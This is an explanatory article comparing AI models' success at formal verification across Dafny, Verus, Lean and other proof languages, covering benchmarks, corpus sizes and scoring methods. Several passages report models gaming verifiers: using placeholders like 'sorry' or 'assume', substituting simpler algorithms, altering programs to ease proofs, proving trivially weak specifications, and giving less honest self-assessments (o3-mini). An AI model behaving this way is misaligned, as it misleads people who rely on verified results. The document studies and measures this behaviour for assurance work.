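# How well AI models handle different formal languages, and what that means for AI-assisted assurance

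## Formal languages, their checkers and how much training data each has

Formal verification uses a machine-checkable proof to show that a program or system design meets its requirements. Developers write these requirements, called the specification, in a formal language, whose rules are exact enough for software to decide whether a text obeys them. A verifier is any tool that accepts or rejects the finished work. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of formal verification back to Alan Turing and observes that it remains niche because it takes much more human labour than programming.

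Large language models could take over much of that labour. They already write ordinary program code, and a growing body of research tests whether they can also write specifications and proofs. The results differ sharply between formal languages. A team doing assurance, the work of giving justified confidence that a system does what it should, therefore affects how much help it will get from a model when it chooses a language. The amount of text that models have seen in a language only partly explains how well they handle it. Understanding the exceptions requires knowing what an author has to do in each language, how much public text exists in it, and what the published scores measure.

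### What an accepted proof guarantees

A unit test checks that a program gives the expected output for one input, while a proof covers every input that the specification allows. Requiring a proof is also a stricter test of a model. In *ALGOVERI*, a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can write a correct program and still fail the task because it left out one line that the proof needs.

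When a verifier accepts a proof, it establishes that the program meets the specification as written. No verifier can check whether the specification expresses what its author meant, a property called fidelity. For example, a specification for sorting might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns the list 1, 2, 3 meets that requirement, and a verifier will rightly accept the proof, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input. Zhao and colleagues checked some of their hardest specifications for this kind of gap by removing each clause in turn and showing, in the proof assistant Lean, that its absence would allow unintended behaviour.

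Published benchmarks do contain holes of this kind. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their machine-translated specifications by hand and found a handful that admitted trivial solutions. Some came from careless translation, and others from human authors whose specifications didn't capture their own descriptions. Zhao and colleagues cite the company Harmonic, which found specification errors in 10% of Verina, a set of Lean programming tasks. Mathematicians face the same problem with theorems. Lean can check a proof down to its axioms, but somebody still has to review the definitions, as Rothgang (2026) reminds newcomers in *Introduction to Mathlib*.

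A model can also get an answer accepted without fully doing the task. Proof languages let an author leave a gap to fill in later. *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for translation between proof assistants, lists the placeholders `sorry` in Lean and Isabelle and `Admitted` in Rocq. Dafny has `assume`, which makes the verifier accept any claim without proof, even a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Benchmarks usually scan for these, but a simpler algorithm under the requested name is harder to catch. Zhao and colleagues give the example of union-find, a data structure for tracking which items belong together, written without the path compression that makes it fast. They had a language model judge whether each accepted program used the algorithm that the task named. Google's Gemini-3 Flash, a December 2025 model that had 15 rounds to revise each answer, scored 55.8% in Dafny on acceptance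 alone and 40.3% after the judge had filtered the results. The judge surely makes mistakes, so the 15.5-point gap is an estimate, but it is far too big to ignore when comparing a published score that counts only acceptance with one that also requires the right algorithm.

(Acceptance also presupposes a sound verifier, and more generally a sound trusted base: everything that must be correct for a checked proof to mean what it claims.)

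### Three families of verifier

The most useful way to sort verifiers, for present purposes, is by what the author has to supply.

With an auto-active verifier, the programmer writes a program, its specification and some hints, and an automatic solver does the rest of the proof. The solver is usually an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The most common hint is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it. Dafny is a programming language designed for this style of work, with integers of unlimited size and no manual memory management. Verus checks programs in Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software, and programmers write the specifications and hints in Rust syntax. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) calls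 Verus the leading choice for system software that has to be reliable. F*, a functional language that researchers have used for verified cryptography, works in much the same way. The weakness of all these tools is that some of the questions the solver has to answer are undecidable. The solver may then run forever or return "unknown", and the programmer has to work out which extra hint would let it finish the proof.

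With a proof assistant the author supplies the proof, step by step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, describe the mechanism. At any moment the proof has a state, which is a list of goals, each with its hypotheses and the conclusion that still needs proving. A tactic is a command that turns one state into another. The author issues tactics until no goals remain, and the system checks the result with a small trusted core, the kernel. The main systems are these:

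- Rocq, which went by the name of Coq until 2025, rests on a constructive type theory and has a long record in program verification.
- Isabelle, in practice mostly Isabelle/HOL, uses classical higher-order logic and offers strong automation.
- HOL Light keeps its trusted core as small as it can.
- Lean is the newest of the four and doubles as a general programming language.

These proof assistants all have tactics that prove routine facts automatically. The proof's author still has to choose the tactic, and often has to cite earlier results by their exact names from a very large library. Zhao and colleagues found that models writing Lean frequently cite lemmas that do not exist.

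Modelling languages describe a design instead of a program. Of these, TLA+ has the best-documented industrial use. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) notes that Amazon Web Services has used it since 2011. A TLA+ author writes a formula `Init` for the permitted starting states and a formula `Next` for the permitted steps. The system's behaviour is then `Init /\ [][Next]_vars`, where `[]` means "always". For a lock service, `Init` might state that nobody holds the lock, `Next` might list the steps "acquire" and "release", and an invariant might require that at most one client hold the lock at a time. A parser, SANY, checks the grammar. Then a model checker, TLC, explores every reachable state of a finite version of the system and reports any that breaks the invariant, without the author supplying a proof.

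Fidelity matters more for model-checking languages than anywhere else. A TLA+ text can parse, pass the checker and still describe the wrong system, for instance because its author left out a fairness condition, which rules out runs where a step that could happen never does. Alloy is similar in that its author describes objects and relations, and a solver searches all cases up to a chosen size. PAT checks models of communicating processes. Event-B fits this group less well because its tools mainly generate proof obligations for a design that the author refines in stages, though it also has model checkers.

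### One function in Dafny and in Lean

The maximum of two integers is small enough to show in full. In the task that most benchmarks set, known as vericoding, the specification comes with the question, and the model has to produce the program together with a proof that meets it. In Dafny:

```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)   // given
  ensures m >= a && m >= b                    // given
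  ensures m == a || m == b                    // given
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }      // the model writes this
}
```

The model writes one line of ordinary code, and the solver supplies every step of the proof. Dafny works out what must be true on each path. If `a >= b`, then `m` equals `a`, and the two `ensures` lines become claims about `a` and `b` alone. Dafny then has the solver check whether any integers satisfy `a >= b` but break one of those claims. None do, and the same is true for the other path, so Dafny accepts the code.

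Here is the same function in Lean:

```lean
def max2 (a b : Int) : Int :=                 -- given
  if a ≥ b then a else b                      -- the model writes this

theorem max2_spec (a b : Int) :               -- given
    max2 a b ≥ a ∧ max2 a b ≥ b ∧             -- given
    (max2 a b = a ∨ max2 a b = b) := by       -- given
  unfold max2                                 -- the model writes this
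  split <;> omega                             -- the model writes this
```

The program and the proof are now separate. `unfold` replaces the name `max2` with its definition, `split` makes a separate goal for each branch of the `if`, and `omega`, a procedure for integer arithmetic, proves both. The arithmetic is therefore automated in Lean as well, but the model had to choose which tactics to use and in what order.

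The example also shows the fidelity problem. Without the second `ensures` line, a program that returns |a| + |b| verifies because its result is never smaller than either number, even though it does not compute the maximum.

The two languages differ most in how they handle loops. Zhao and colleagues print a search through a sorted list for the first element that is at least as large as a target. In their Dafny version, the model has to supply three invariants along with the loop. One gives the range of the two position markers. The others state that everything before the lower marker is smaller than the target, and that everything from the upper marker onwards is at least as large. The solver confirms that these hold at the start, that each pass preserves them and that they imply the specification at the end, but it does not generate them. The code also includes one hint, an `assert` that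 all the remaining elements are large enough, which the solver proves from the list being sorted without further help.

In the Lean version, the model has to spell that reasoning out. It writes a recursive function that returns the position along with a proof that the position is right. It applies the sortedness hypothesis to two particular positions and then cites the library's lemma on chaining inequalities by name, a step that Dafny covers with one `assert`. The Verus version follows similar logic to the Dafny one but adds invariants to record that the list is still sorted and its length unchanged. It also converts Rust's machine integers into mathematical ones by hand. If the model forgets a conversion, verification fails even if the argument is sound.

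### How much public text each language has

A low-resource language is one with little public text for a model to learn from. Every formal language is low-resource compared with Python. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025) reports that 409 GitHub repositories contained Dafny code in January 2025, against more than 15 million with Python.

Even these small numbers overstate the supply, because much of the text is duplicate or broken. *DafnyBench* (2024) started with about 15,000 public Dafny files, of which about 5,000 were distinct. It then removed files that failed to verify and those from one existing benchmark, which left 1,112. *Re:Form* (2025), which trained models to write Dafny, had about 1,200 usable samples after its own clean-up.

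TLA+ and Verus have equally little training data, or less. The proof assistants have far more, because volunteers have spent decades building shared libraries. Isabelle's main collection, the Archive of Formal Proofs, publishes its totals on its *Statistics* page. Lean's mathematical library is Mathlib. Rocq has no single archive, so *Extraction and Search in Rocq* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) provides the best recent count, using a tool that extracts theorems from separate open-source projects.

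| Language | What the figure counts | Size | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ | specifications in the TLA+ Foundation's examples repository | 205, in 98 projects | Bisharat and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Verus | open-source verified systems | 8 systems, under 200,000 lines | *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, 2026 |
| Dafny | distinct public files on GitHub | about 5,000; 1,112 after checking and exclusions | *DafnyBench*, files to the end of 2023 |
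| Rocq | theorems in 32 open-source projects | 71,795 | Fang and Xiong, June 2026 |
| Lean | Mathlib | 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions | Rothgang, August 2026 |
| Isabelle | Archive of Formal Proofs | 1,024 entries, about 325,400 lemmas, about 5.42 million lines | Archive of Formal Proofs, undated running counter |

The counts in this table can't be used to rank the languages, because files, lines and theorems are different units, and each can be counted in more than one way even within one language. For example, van Doorn (2025) announced in *2 million* that Mathlib had passed 2 million lines. Another contributor then ran two standard counting programs on the library's main folders and got about 1.93 million lines in total, or about 1.25 million without comments and blank lines.

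Theorems are even harder to count. Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, wanted to compare the big libraries by counting only what people had stated themselves. Mathlib's own statistics overcount because they include lemmas that the system generates automatically, such as the additive version of a theorem about multiplication. Searching for the words "theorem" and "lemma" misses real results. For example, Lean's version of the Heine–Borel theorem, a standard result in first-year analysis, is stored as an "instance", a kind of declaration that Huch had planned to leave out.

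*RocqStar* (2025) collected 76,524 statements from only four Rocq projects, more than Fang and Xiong found in 32. It treated each intermediate state of a proof as a separate small theorem, which roughly quadrupled the data. That may be a sensible way to count training data, but it doesn't measure how much Rocq code people have written.

The size of the Isabelle archive relative to Mathlib depends on the unit. The archive is about 1.1 times the size of Mathlib by lemmas and theorems, but about 2.7 times by lines, using van Doorn's October 2025 figure of 2 million lines for Mathlib, which has grown since. Lines are probably the less flawed unit for comparing proof assistants. *ITPEval* has the same 16 mathematical files in several systems, and they run to 2,902 lines in Lean, 2,725 in Rocq and 2,966 in Isabelle. The Isabelle files were written as close translations, though, which explains some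 of that agreement. In *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, an editor's talk with figures for 2025, Eberl cautions that the libraries aren't directly comparable, then estimates the archive at two to three times the size of Mathlib. He adds that all Rocq packages together would be much bigger than either, but that they are scattered, mutually incompatible and full of duplication. The Rocq figure in the table is therefore a lower bound, possibly far below the total.

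A model can also draw on more than a language's own corpus when writing in that language. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* introduces VeruSyn, a pipeline that generates machine-checked Verus examples because so few exist. Yet it reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 already writes good Verus proofs for real systems. The paper conjectures that the model's deep knowledge of Rust makes up for the shortage of Verus examples. If so, the Verus row badly understates how much relevant training data models have.

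### What a score counts

Language models produce text with some randomness, so a model can write a correct proof on one attempt and an incorrect one on the next, even when the question is the same. Researchers therefore state how many attempts they allowed. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k independent attempts.

Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy figure. The standard method is to run a larger number n, count the c attempts that succeed, and compute for each task

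pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all turn out to be failures. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task and 3 succeed. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For pass@5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures, out of C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five attempts, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. (When fewer than k attempts failed, the fraction is zero and the task scores 100%.) The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

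The same model scores 30% or 92% depending on k, so a score reported without k means very little. A published pass@1 also can't be converted into a pass@5. A model with a pass@1 of 30% might always solve the same three tasks in ten and never the others, so its pass@5 would also be 30%. If it instead had a 30% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@5 would be about 83%.

Verifiers also make repair rounds possible, in which the model sees the verifier's error messages and revises its answer. Pass@k does not describe these attempts, because each builds on the last and they are therefore not independent. On most of their benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues gave each model "5 attempts" per task in a single chain, with the errors fed back each time, so the results are not pass@5 scores, although the wording may suggest it. Zhao and colleagues allowed most models one chain of 15 rounds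 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex one of eight. They also ran the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with ten chains of 15. For one of those, GPT-OSS-120B, the extra chains raised the filtered Dafny score from 13.5% to 28.6%. That 28.6% is not directly comparable with Gemini-3 Flash's 40.3%, because GPT-OSS-120B had up to 150 tries per task and Gemini-3 Flash had up to 15.

The evidence suggests that a repair round isn't worth any fixed number of fresh attempts, because its value varies greatly between models. Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its Dafny pass rate over its repair rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three. When Zhao and colleagues held GPT-OSS-120B's total number of generations fixed, repairing old answers did no better than starting afresh and was often worse.

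Some papers mix the two kinds of budget. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* reports "Accuracy@100 with 5 rounds of debugging", which combines many samples with several repairs. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, here chiefly a verifier, a library search and a file editor, so a single attempt can involve many steps. The same paper reports that an agent proved 871 of 2,000 small Rust programs "in one try", but that try was a whole session in which the agent could read the program, run Verus, study the errors and edit the proof repeatedly. If an agent scores 44% in Verus with one session per program and a model without tools scores 30% in Lean with a single attempt, the difference is not evidence that models handle Verus better.

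## The same programs verified in Dafny, Verus and Lean

A fair comparison of formal languages gives one model the same tasks in each language, with the same number of attempts. Two benchmarks, from September 2025 and 2026, come close to this, and in both, models did far better in Dafny than in Verus or Lean. This order doesn't follow corpus size, since Lean has far more public text than Dafny. Newer models that work as agents have since closed most of the gap on small programs, and how they closed it helps explain what caused it.

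### Translated tasks: the vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They took tasks from older benchmarks, from Python programming exercises and from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays. A language model then translated specifications between the three languages. If the verifier found errors in a translation, the model received them and tried again. A model also compared each result with its source, to catch conditions that had disappeared or become trivial.

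The team set aside tasks that failed these checks and separately reported about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. That left 2,100 to 2,400 tasks in each language. Nine models tried them, each with a chain of five attempts per task, or ten for one group of hard tasks.

| Vericoding benchmark, September 2025 | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
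| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |

No single model achieved the scores in the top row, which are the ones people usually quote. To get 82.2% in Dafny, a user would have to run all nine models on every task and keep whatever the verifier accepted. Pooling the models' results also raises scores proportionally more in the weaker languages. It lifted Lean's score by half over the best single model, but Dafny's by only about a fifth. The GPT-5 row is the cleanest comparison of languages because only the language changes. In that row, Dafny's score is 3.7 times Lean's.

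Much of the gap between Lean and Verus comes from a group of 603 specifications of NumPy functions. The Lean version states these as Hoare triples, which specify that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds afterwards. Lean had only recently gained `mvcgen`, a feature that breaks such statements into smaller goals. The nine models together solved 7.6% of these tasks in Lean. Without this group, their combined success rate is about 33% in Lean and 40% in Verus, so the gap shrinks from 17.5 points to 7. Dafny stays far ahead at about 84%.

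Flawed specifications and translations may distort the comparison between languages. Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so roughly a quarter of the successes solved a different problem from the one intended. Many of the weak specifications were in Verus, which would tend to raise its score. Models also did not do best in the language a task was originally written in. For example, the Verina tasks were written in Lean, yet the nine models solved 87.3% of them in Dafny and 25.4% in Lean.

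The order also holds on a stricter selection of tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis that returned to the Lean part of the benchmark, kept three groups of tasks as high quality and excluded the rest because of their specifications. On those three groups, the 2025 unions come to about 85% in Dafny, 54% in Verus and 31% in Lean.

### Aligned tasks: AlgoVeri

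Zhao and colleagues considered the translated tasks too uneven for comparing languages. Success could require full correctness in one language and little more than safe array access in another. So for AlgoVeri, specialists wrote and reviewed the specifications of 77 textbook algorithms by hand, so that every definition and condition has the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Lean specifications are not ones a Lean user would naturally write, which may make them harder to prove.

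The tasks are also harder than most in the vericoding benchmark. Many concern a property of a whole data structure. For example, proving that insertion keeps an entire red–black tree (a self-balancing search tree) balanced is much harder than proving that one rotation preserves the order of the keys, which is fairly easy.

With only 77 problems, counts are easier to read than percentages. In each cell below, the first number is how many programs the verifier accepted, and the second is how many remained after a language model filtered them.

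| AlgoVeri, problems solved out of 77 | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, one chain of 8 rounds | 38 → 33 | 11 → 9 | 18 → 9 |
| Gemini-3 Flash, one chain of 15 rounds | 43 → 31 | 20 → 19 | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten chains of 15 rounds | 34 → 22 | 10 → 8 | 20 → 11 |
| Qwen3-235B, ten chains of 15 rounds | 25 → 23 | 10 → 10 | 5 → 5 |

The filter rejects programs that replace the requested algorithm with a simpler one or cheat in ways that pass the verifier. It removed half of GPT-5.3 Codex's Lean programs but only two of its 11 Verus programs. A possible reason is that the author has to write out the proof in Lean, which makes simple recursive programs especially attractive.

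Dafny leads by a clear margin in every row. The order of Lean and Verus varies by model. GPT-5.3 Codex solved nine problems in each, Gemini-3 Flash did three times as well in Verus as in Lean, and GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better in Lean. The vericoding benchmark's order of Dafny, Verus, Lean is therefore not a general ranking. Models solved hardly any of the hardest graph problems in any of the three languages.

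Zhao and colleagues also tracked how Gemini-3 Flash's answers changed over its repair rounds. Its success rate kept climbing in Verus as well as in Dafny, though less steeply. The errors it made along the way differed from language to language:

- In Dafny it fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds. It could then spend the remaining rounds on invariants and assertions, which are the real substance of the proof.
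- In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds. Verus code has to satisfy Rust's rules and the verifier's own rules at once, and many answers never got far enough for the solver to examine the logic.
- In Lean it kept citing lemmas and tactics that do not exist. When it did find real ones, it often failed to apply them correctly.

(The categories don't match perfectly. Lean treats proofs as typed expressions, so Zhao and colleagues counted its type mismatches as failed proofs.)

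### Results with other verifiers

In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025) tested Dafny, Verus and Nagini, which verifies programs written in a subset of Python. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished programs with specifications and asked it to add the missing hints. The model had five runs per program, each with up to five rounds, and a program counted as solved if any run succeeded. It solved 113 of 132 programs in Dafny (86%), 70 of 106 in Nagini (66%) and 25 of 55 in Verus (45%). The three sets are different selections from the same Python benchmark, so the exact gaps mean little, but the order agrees with the later work.

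*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It tested nine models on 154 tasks from an annual verification contest, using seven tools: Dafny, Verus, Why3, VeriFast, VerCors, Frama-C and CBMC, a bounded model checker for C. Models received only a description in English and had to write the specification, the program and the proof. Across the nine models, with five attempts each, the average pass rate was 18.1% in CBMC, 8.2% in Verus, 4.5% in Dafny and between 0.4% and 5.3% in the other four tools. Deng and colleagues suggest that CBMC and Verus did well because their input looks like C and Rust, which models know.

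A simpler explanation is that the models wrote weak specifications. Since each model chose what to prove, it could pass by proving something trivial. Deng and colleagues also asked each model whether its accepted specification matched the task, and found the answers from OpenAI's o3-mini less honest. The other eight models produced 80 accepted solutions in Verus but judged only 6 of them to match. In Dafny they produced 47 and judged 31 to match. By that count, Dafny is again well ahead of Verus, and about level with CBMC. Self-assessment is a crude measure, but a manual check of some solutions broadly supported the models' judgments.

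The same study has an easier version that supplies part of a human-written solution, which leaves models less freedom to choose an easy specification. There Dafny came first of the five tools tested, at 21.5%, with VeriFast next at 9.9%. (It had no tasks for Verus or CBMC.)

### Why Dafny came first

Automation surely accounts for part of the gap between Dafny and Lean, but something else must be lowering the scores in Verus. Verus and Nagini also use an SMT solver for their proofs, yet both scored well below Dafny. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 33 AlgoVeri problems in Dafny and nine in Verus, the same number as in Lean, which has far less automation of this kind.

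Machine-level types are a plausible explanation, because people writing Verus, unlike those writing Dafny, have to convert between fixed-size and mathematical integers. Shefer and colleagues counted the errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made. In Verus, type errors were by far the most common, with 192 cases, compared with 28 where the solver could not show that a loop preserved its invariant. In Dafny, these invariant failures were the most common error, with 175 cases. In one of their Verus examples, the model wrote `pos` where it needed `pos as int`.

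Mistakes like that seem to come more from unfamiliarity than from a limit on reasoning. Fixed-size integers do add some work that practice can't remove, because programmers have to prove that arithmetic never overflows. Yet Shefer and colleagues recorded only 14 overflow or underflow errors. The true number may be higher, since Verus doesn't check for overflow in a program that has a type error. Still, if conversions and syntax caused most of the Verus deficit, it should shrink as models see more Verus code or get better at using error messages.

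Shefer and colleagues attribute Dafny's lead to familiarity, because Dafny is more popular than Nagini or Verus and has more public code. Their Nagini results complicate that explanation, because Nagini programs are Python programs, and models have seen more Python than almost anything else. Knowing Python sometimes led models to write chained comparisons such as `a < b < c`, which Python allows but Nagini rejects, so knowing the host language evidently doesn't replace knowing the verifier. Nagini's most frequent problem was the timeout, with 468 cases. Timeouts come from the tool and give the model almost no clue about what to fix, and more training text might not fix them.

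The vericoding benchmark contains a better test of familiarity, because it has two groups of NumPy tasks that can be compared within the same language. In Dafny, the nine models together solved 75.9% of the simple group and 77.9% of the group that Lean states as Hoare triples, so the two were about equally hard. In Lean, they solved 52.5% and 7.6%. Hoare triples, a new way of writing specifications and proofs in Lean, seem to have lowered the success rate by about 45 points. The simple group has only 59 tasks, but the drop is too large to be noise. The new feature may also be harder in itself. The drop helps to explain how Lean could have the largest corpus of the three languages and the lowest overall score, since most of that corpus covers other parts of Lean.

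Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that models scored low in Lean because their Lean training was mostly mathematics. The abstract of *VeriSoftBench* (2026) supports this. The benchmark contains 500 proof tasks from open-source Lean projects in formal methods, where proofs depend on project-specific definitions. Provers tuned for Mathlib-style mathematics transferred poorly to these tasks. Success rates also fell as proofs relied on longer chains of project definitions.

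However, mathematical training apparently helped provers somewhat with program proofs, though it did not cover much of what those proofs need. On Verina's 189 Lean programs, provers specialised in mathematics solved about 11% in the original evaluation, while the best general model solved 3.6%, according to *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026).

The test setup may also explain part of the Lean deficit. A person writing a Lean proof looks at the remaining goals after every step, but models in the vericoding benchmark received the state of the proof at most five times per task, as Bursuc and colleagues point out. This limit affects Dafny less because a Dafny author normally submits a whole program and reads the errors.

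### How far Lean has caught up

Early scores in Lean were low, even on Verina's short tasks, which have a median of nine lines of code and four of specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave models a correct program and its specification and asked for the proof. The best result was 3.6%, by OpenAI's o4-mini with one attempt. In the later conference version, the best was 4.9%, by OpenAI's o3, also with one attempt. Repair raised scores more on the basic half of the benchmark, where o4-mini went from 7.4% to 22.2% after 64 rounds, than on the advanced half, where it went from 1.2% to 6.2%.

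By December 2025, Aristotle, a prover that Harmonic first built for mathematics, had scored 96.8% on the benchmark, according to the company's *Aristotle Learns to Code*. That score combines 160 statements that Aristotle proved, about 85% of the total, with another 23 that it disproved by finding counterexamples (Shanker, 2025, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*). The counterexamples mean that roughly one task in eight was false as written, so no prover could have scored above 88% on the original measure.

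Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested general models in *P³*, giving agents only a specification and asking for both the program and the proof in Lean. An ordinary agent running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8% of Verina, and 74.6% when it first had to plan the program and the proof together. The same change raised the score of Google's Gemini-3-Pro from 59.3% to 72.0%.

Their running example shows why planning matters in Lean. The task is to find the largest number in a non-empty list. One program compares the first element with the maximum of the rest, and the proof can follow the same pattern, using the result for the shorter list at each step. Another program walks through the list while carrying the largest number seen so far. It is shorter, but it can't be proved directly from the specification in Lean. Whoever writes the proof first has to invent a more general lemma that holds for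 any starting number. If a model writes the program without planning the proof, this problem appears only after the proof has failed. On a harder task, deletion from a kind of red–black tree, one attempt without such planning still had no proof after 6,344 lines, while the agent that planned first finished in 1,105.

Results on larger Lean projects have improved too. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (May 2026) reports that the company's own prover, Aleph, scored 94% on a set of 100 VeriSoftBench tasks, against 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini-3-Pro. These are the company's own figures, and the systems may have had different budgets. Aristotle, despite its background in mathematics, scored only four points higher than Gemini-3-Pro, a general model.

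Models' scores on Dafny rose earlier. The longest record comes from DafnyBench, which asks a model to restore the hints removed from 782 programs. Claude 3 Opus scored 68% in June 2024. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues used the original prompts and recorded 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 and about 96% for all the models they tested combined.

That last figure is probably too high. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, found that 70 of the 782 programs no longer compiled after the benchmark's makers removed the hints. A model that only added hints could therefore reach 91% at most, so some of the combined successes must have come from programs that the models had repaired or altered. Banerjee and colleagues also found that models sometimes changed the program to make the proof easier, for instance by starting a variable at `a` instead of `a+1`. With the broken programs fixed and such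 changes blocked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 86% in ten attempts, helped by a short list of general proof hints and a routine that deleted unnecessary invariants. DafnyBench now has little room left to measure further progress, and it tests local repairs rather than proofs that span a whole repository (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026).

The strongest evidence that Lean has caught up comes from work on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competition problems in Rust with specifications in Verus. Its makers reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, proved 13.95% of them in Verus when given one attempt and no chance to revise. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) translates the same programs into Lean, along with restated specifications. Agents running Claude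 Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, covering all 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

Comparing the 13.95% for Verus with the 100% for Lean would badly mislead anyone choosing between them, because the Lean agents used a newer model, had up to 40 official checks per theorem and could run Lean as often as they liked between checks. The paper, which comes from the company that built the translation tool, includes a much better comparison. Serbanuta and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, under VeriContest's own protocol, and it failed on one. With this model, the difference between Verus and Lean on these programs is therefore at most a problem or two in 50.

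More interaction with Lean helped but wasn't enough by itself. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in the same kind of loop, with up to ten official checks per theorem, and failed all 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight of the ten at its lowest effort setting and all ten at every higher one. Nearly all the other current models that Serbanuta and colleagues tried proved nine or ten, while GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of them, reached eight only at high effort. Most of the improvement over Haiku 4.5 must therefore come from better models. Skill in Lean has risen just as fast in mathematics, where four systems scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) in October.

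The languages may now differ mainly in how much work a proof takes. In one VeriContest problem, a function reverses the digits of an integer. Opus 5.5 had not seen the human-checked Verus proof, but it found essentially the same loop invariant for its Lean proof. It then needed about 150 lines of Lean to complete the argument. Agents can write those lines easily, so the solver's help matters less than it did when a model had five attempts. This is less certain for AlgoVeri's algorithms, which are harder. A current model would have to attempt all 77 in all three languages to show whether Dafny keeps any of its lead there.

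An agent may also have to write the specification itself. In Stanford's *VeriBench*, an agent is given a Python program and must write a Lean version with its own specifications and theorems. The full set has 884 tasks, some of them pairs of safe and unsafe functions that only the right safety theorem can distinguish. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 produced files that always compiled, but its theorems covered only about 10% of what the reference files state. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did about the same, and Leanstral v2, a model specialised in Lean, covered about 6%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they are estimated by a language model that agrees only moderately with human raters. All three systems also predate the models that solved VeriContest. Even so, they failed mainly at deciding what to prove, and choosing between Dafny, Verus and Lean would not fix that.

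## The same theorems in Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light

Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light are easier to compare with one another than with Dafny or Verus, because in all four the author has to write the proof. *ITPEval*, from July 2026, is the first benchmark to test translation between all four using the same theorems. The models it tested had one attempt and no tools, and did worst at writing statements in Lean. Yet in the same year, other researchers reported scores above 90% in Lean, including for one of the same models. These differences seem to come mostly from the tasks and test setups rather than the languages.

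### How ITPEval matches its tasks

The benchmark has 390 items, each of which exists in all four systems. They come from three sources:

- 16 are self-contained files that state their own definitions and axioms, so a translator needs no library.
- 58 come from a well-known list of 100 classical theorems, such as the irrationality of √2. Each community wrote its own version, using its own library.
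- 316 are competition problems from miniF2F, a widely used set of school and olympiad mathematics. These have statements only.

A model receives a file in one of the four systems and has to write the matching file in another, which gives twelve translation directions. In statement translation, a placeholder replaces every proof. Proof translation, which excludes miniF2F, requires a complete file with every lemma proved. The target verifier has to accept the whole file, so one wrong name can make a file of 20 lemmas fail.

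Three of the five models were closed (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two had open weights (Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). GPT-5.5 scored highest on both tasks, translating 29.1% of statements and 10.5% of proofs. The two figures cover different material because 81% of the statement tasks, but none of the proof tasks, come from miniF2F. On the 74 items that have both a statement task and a proof task, it translated 22.2% of statements and 10.5% of proofs.

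The gap between self-contained files and library files is larger. GPT-5.5 translated 29.7% of proofs in self-contained files and 5.2% in library files. *ITPEval* attributes this mainly to mismatched libraries. To translate a proof that cites a Mathlib lemma into Isabelle, the translator has to know the equivalent Isabelle result or be able to prove it.

File length must also account for some of the gap, because the self-contained files average about 10 lemmas and the library files about 21. If a model had the same chance of getting each lemma right in both groups, and its errors were independent, a success rate of 29.7% on files of 10 lemmas would fall to about 8% on files of 21 without any library problem. Errors in one file are surely not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the raw gap overstates the effect of libraries.

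### Why the direction of translation matters

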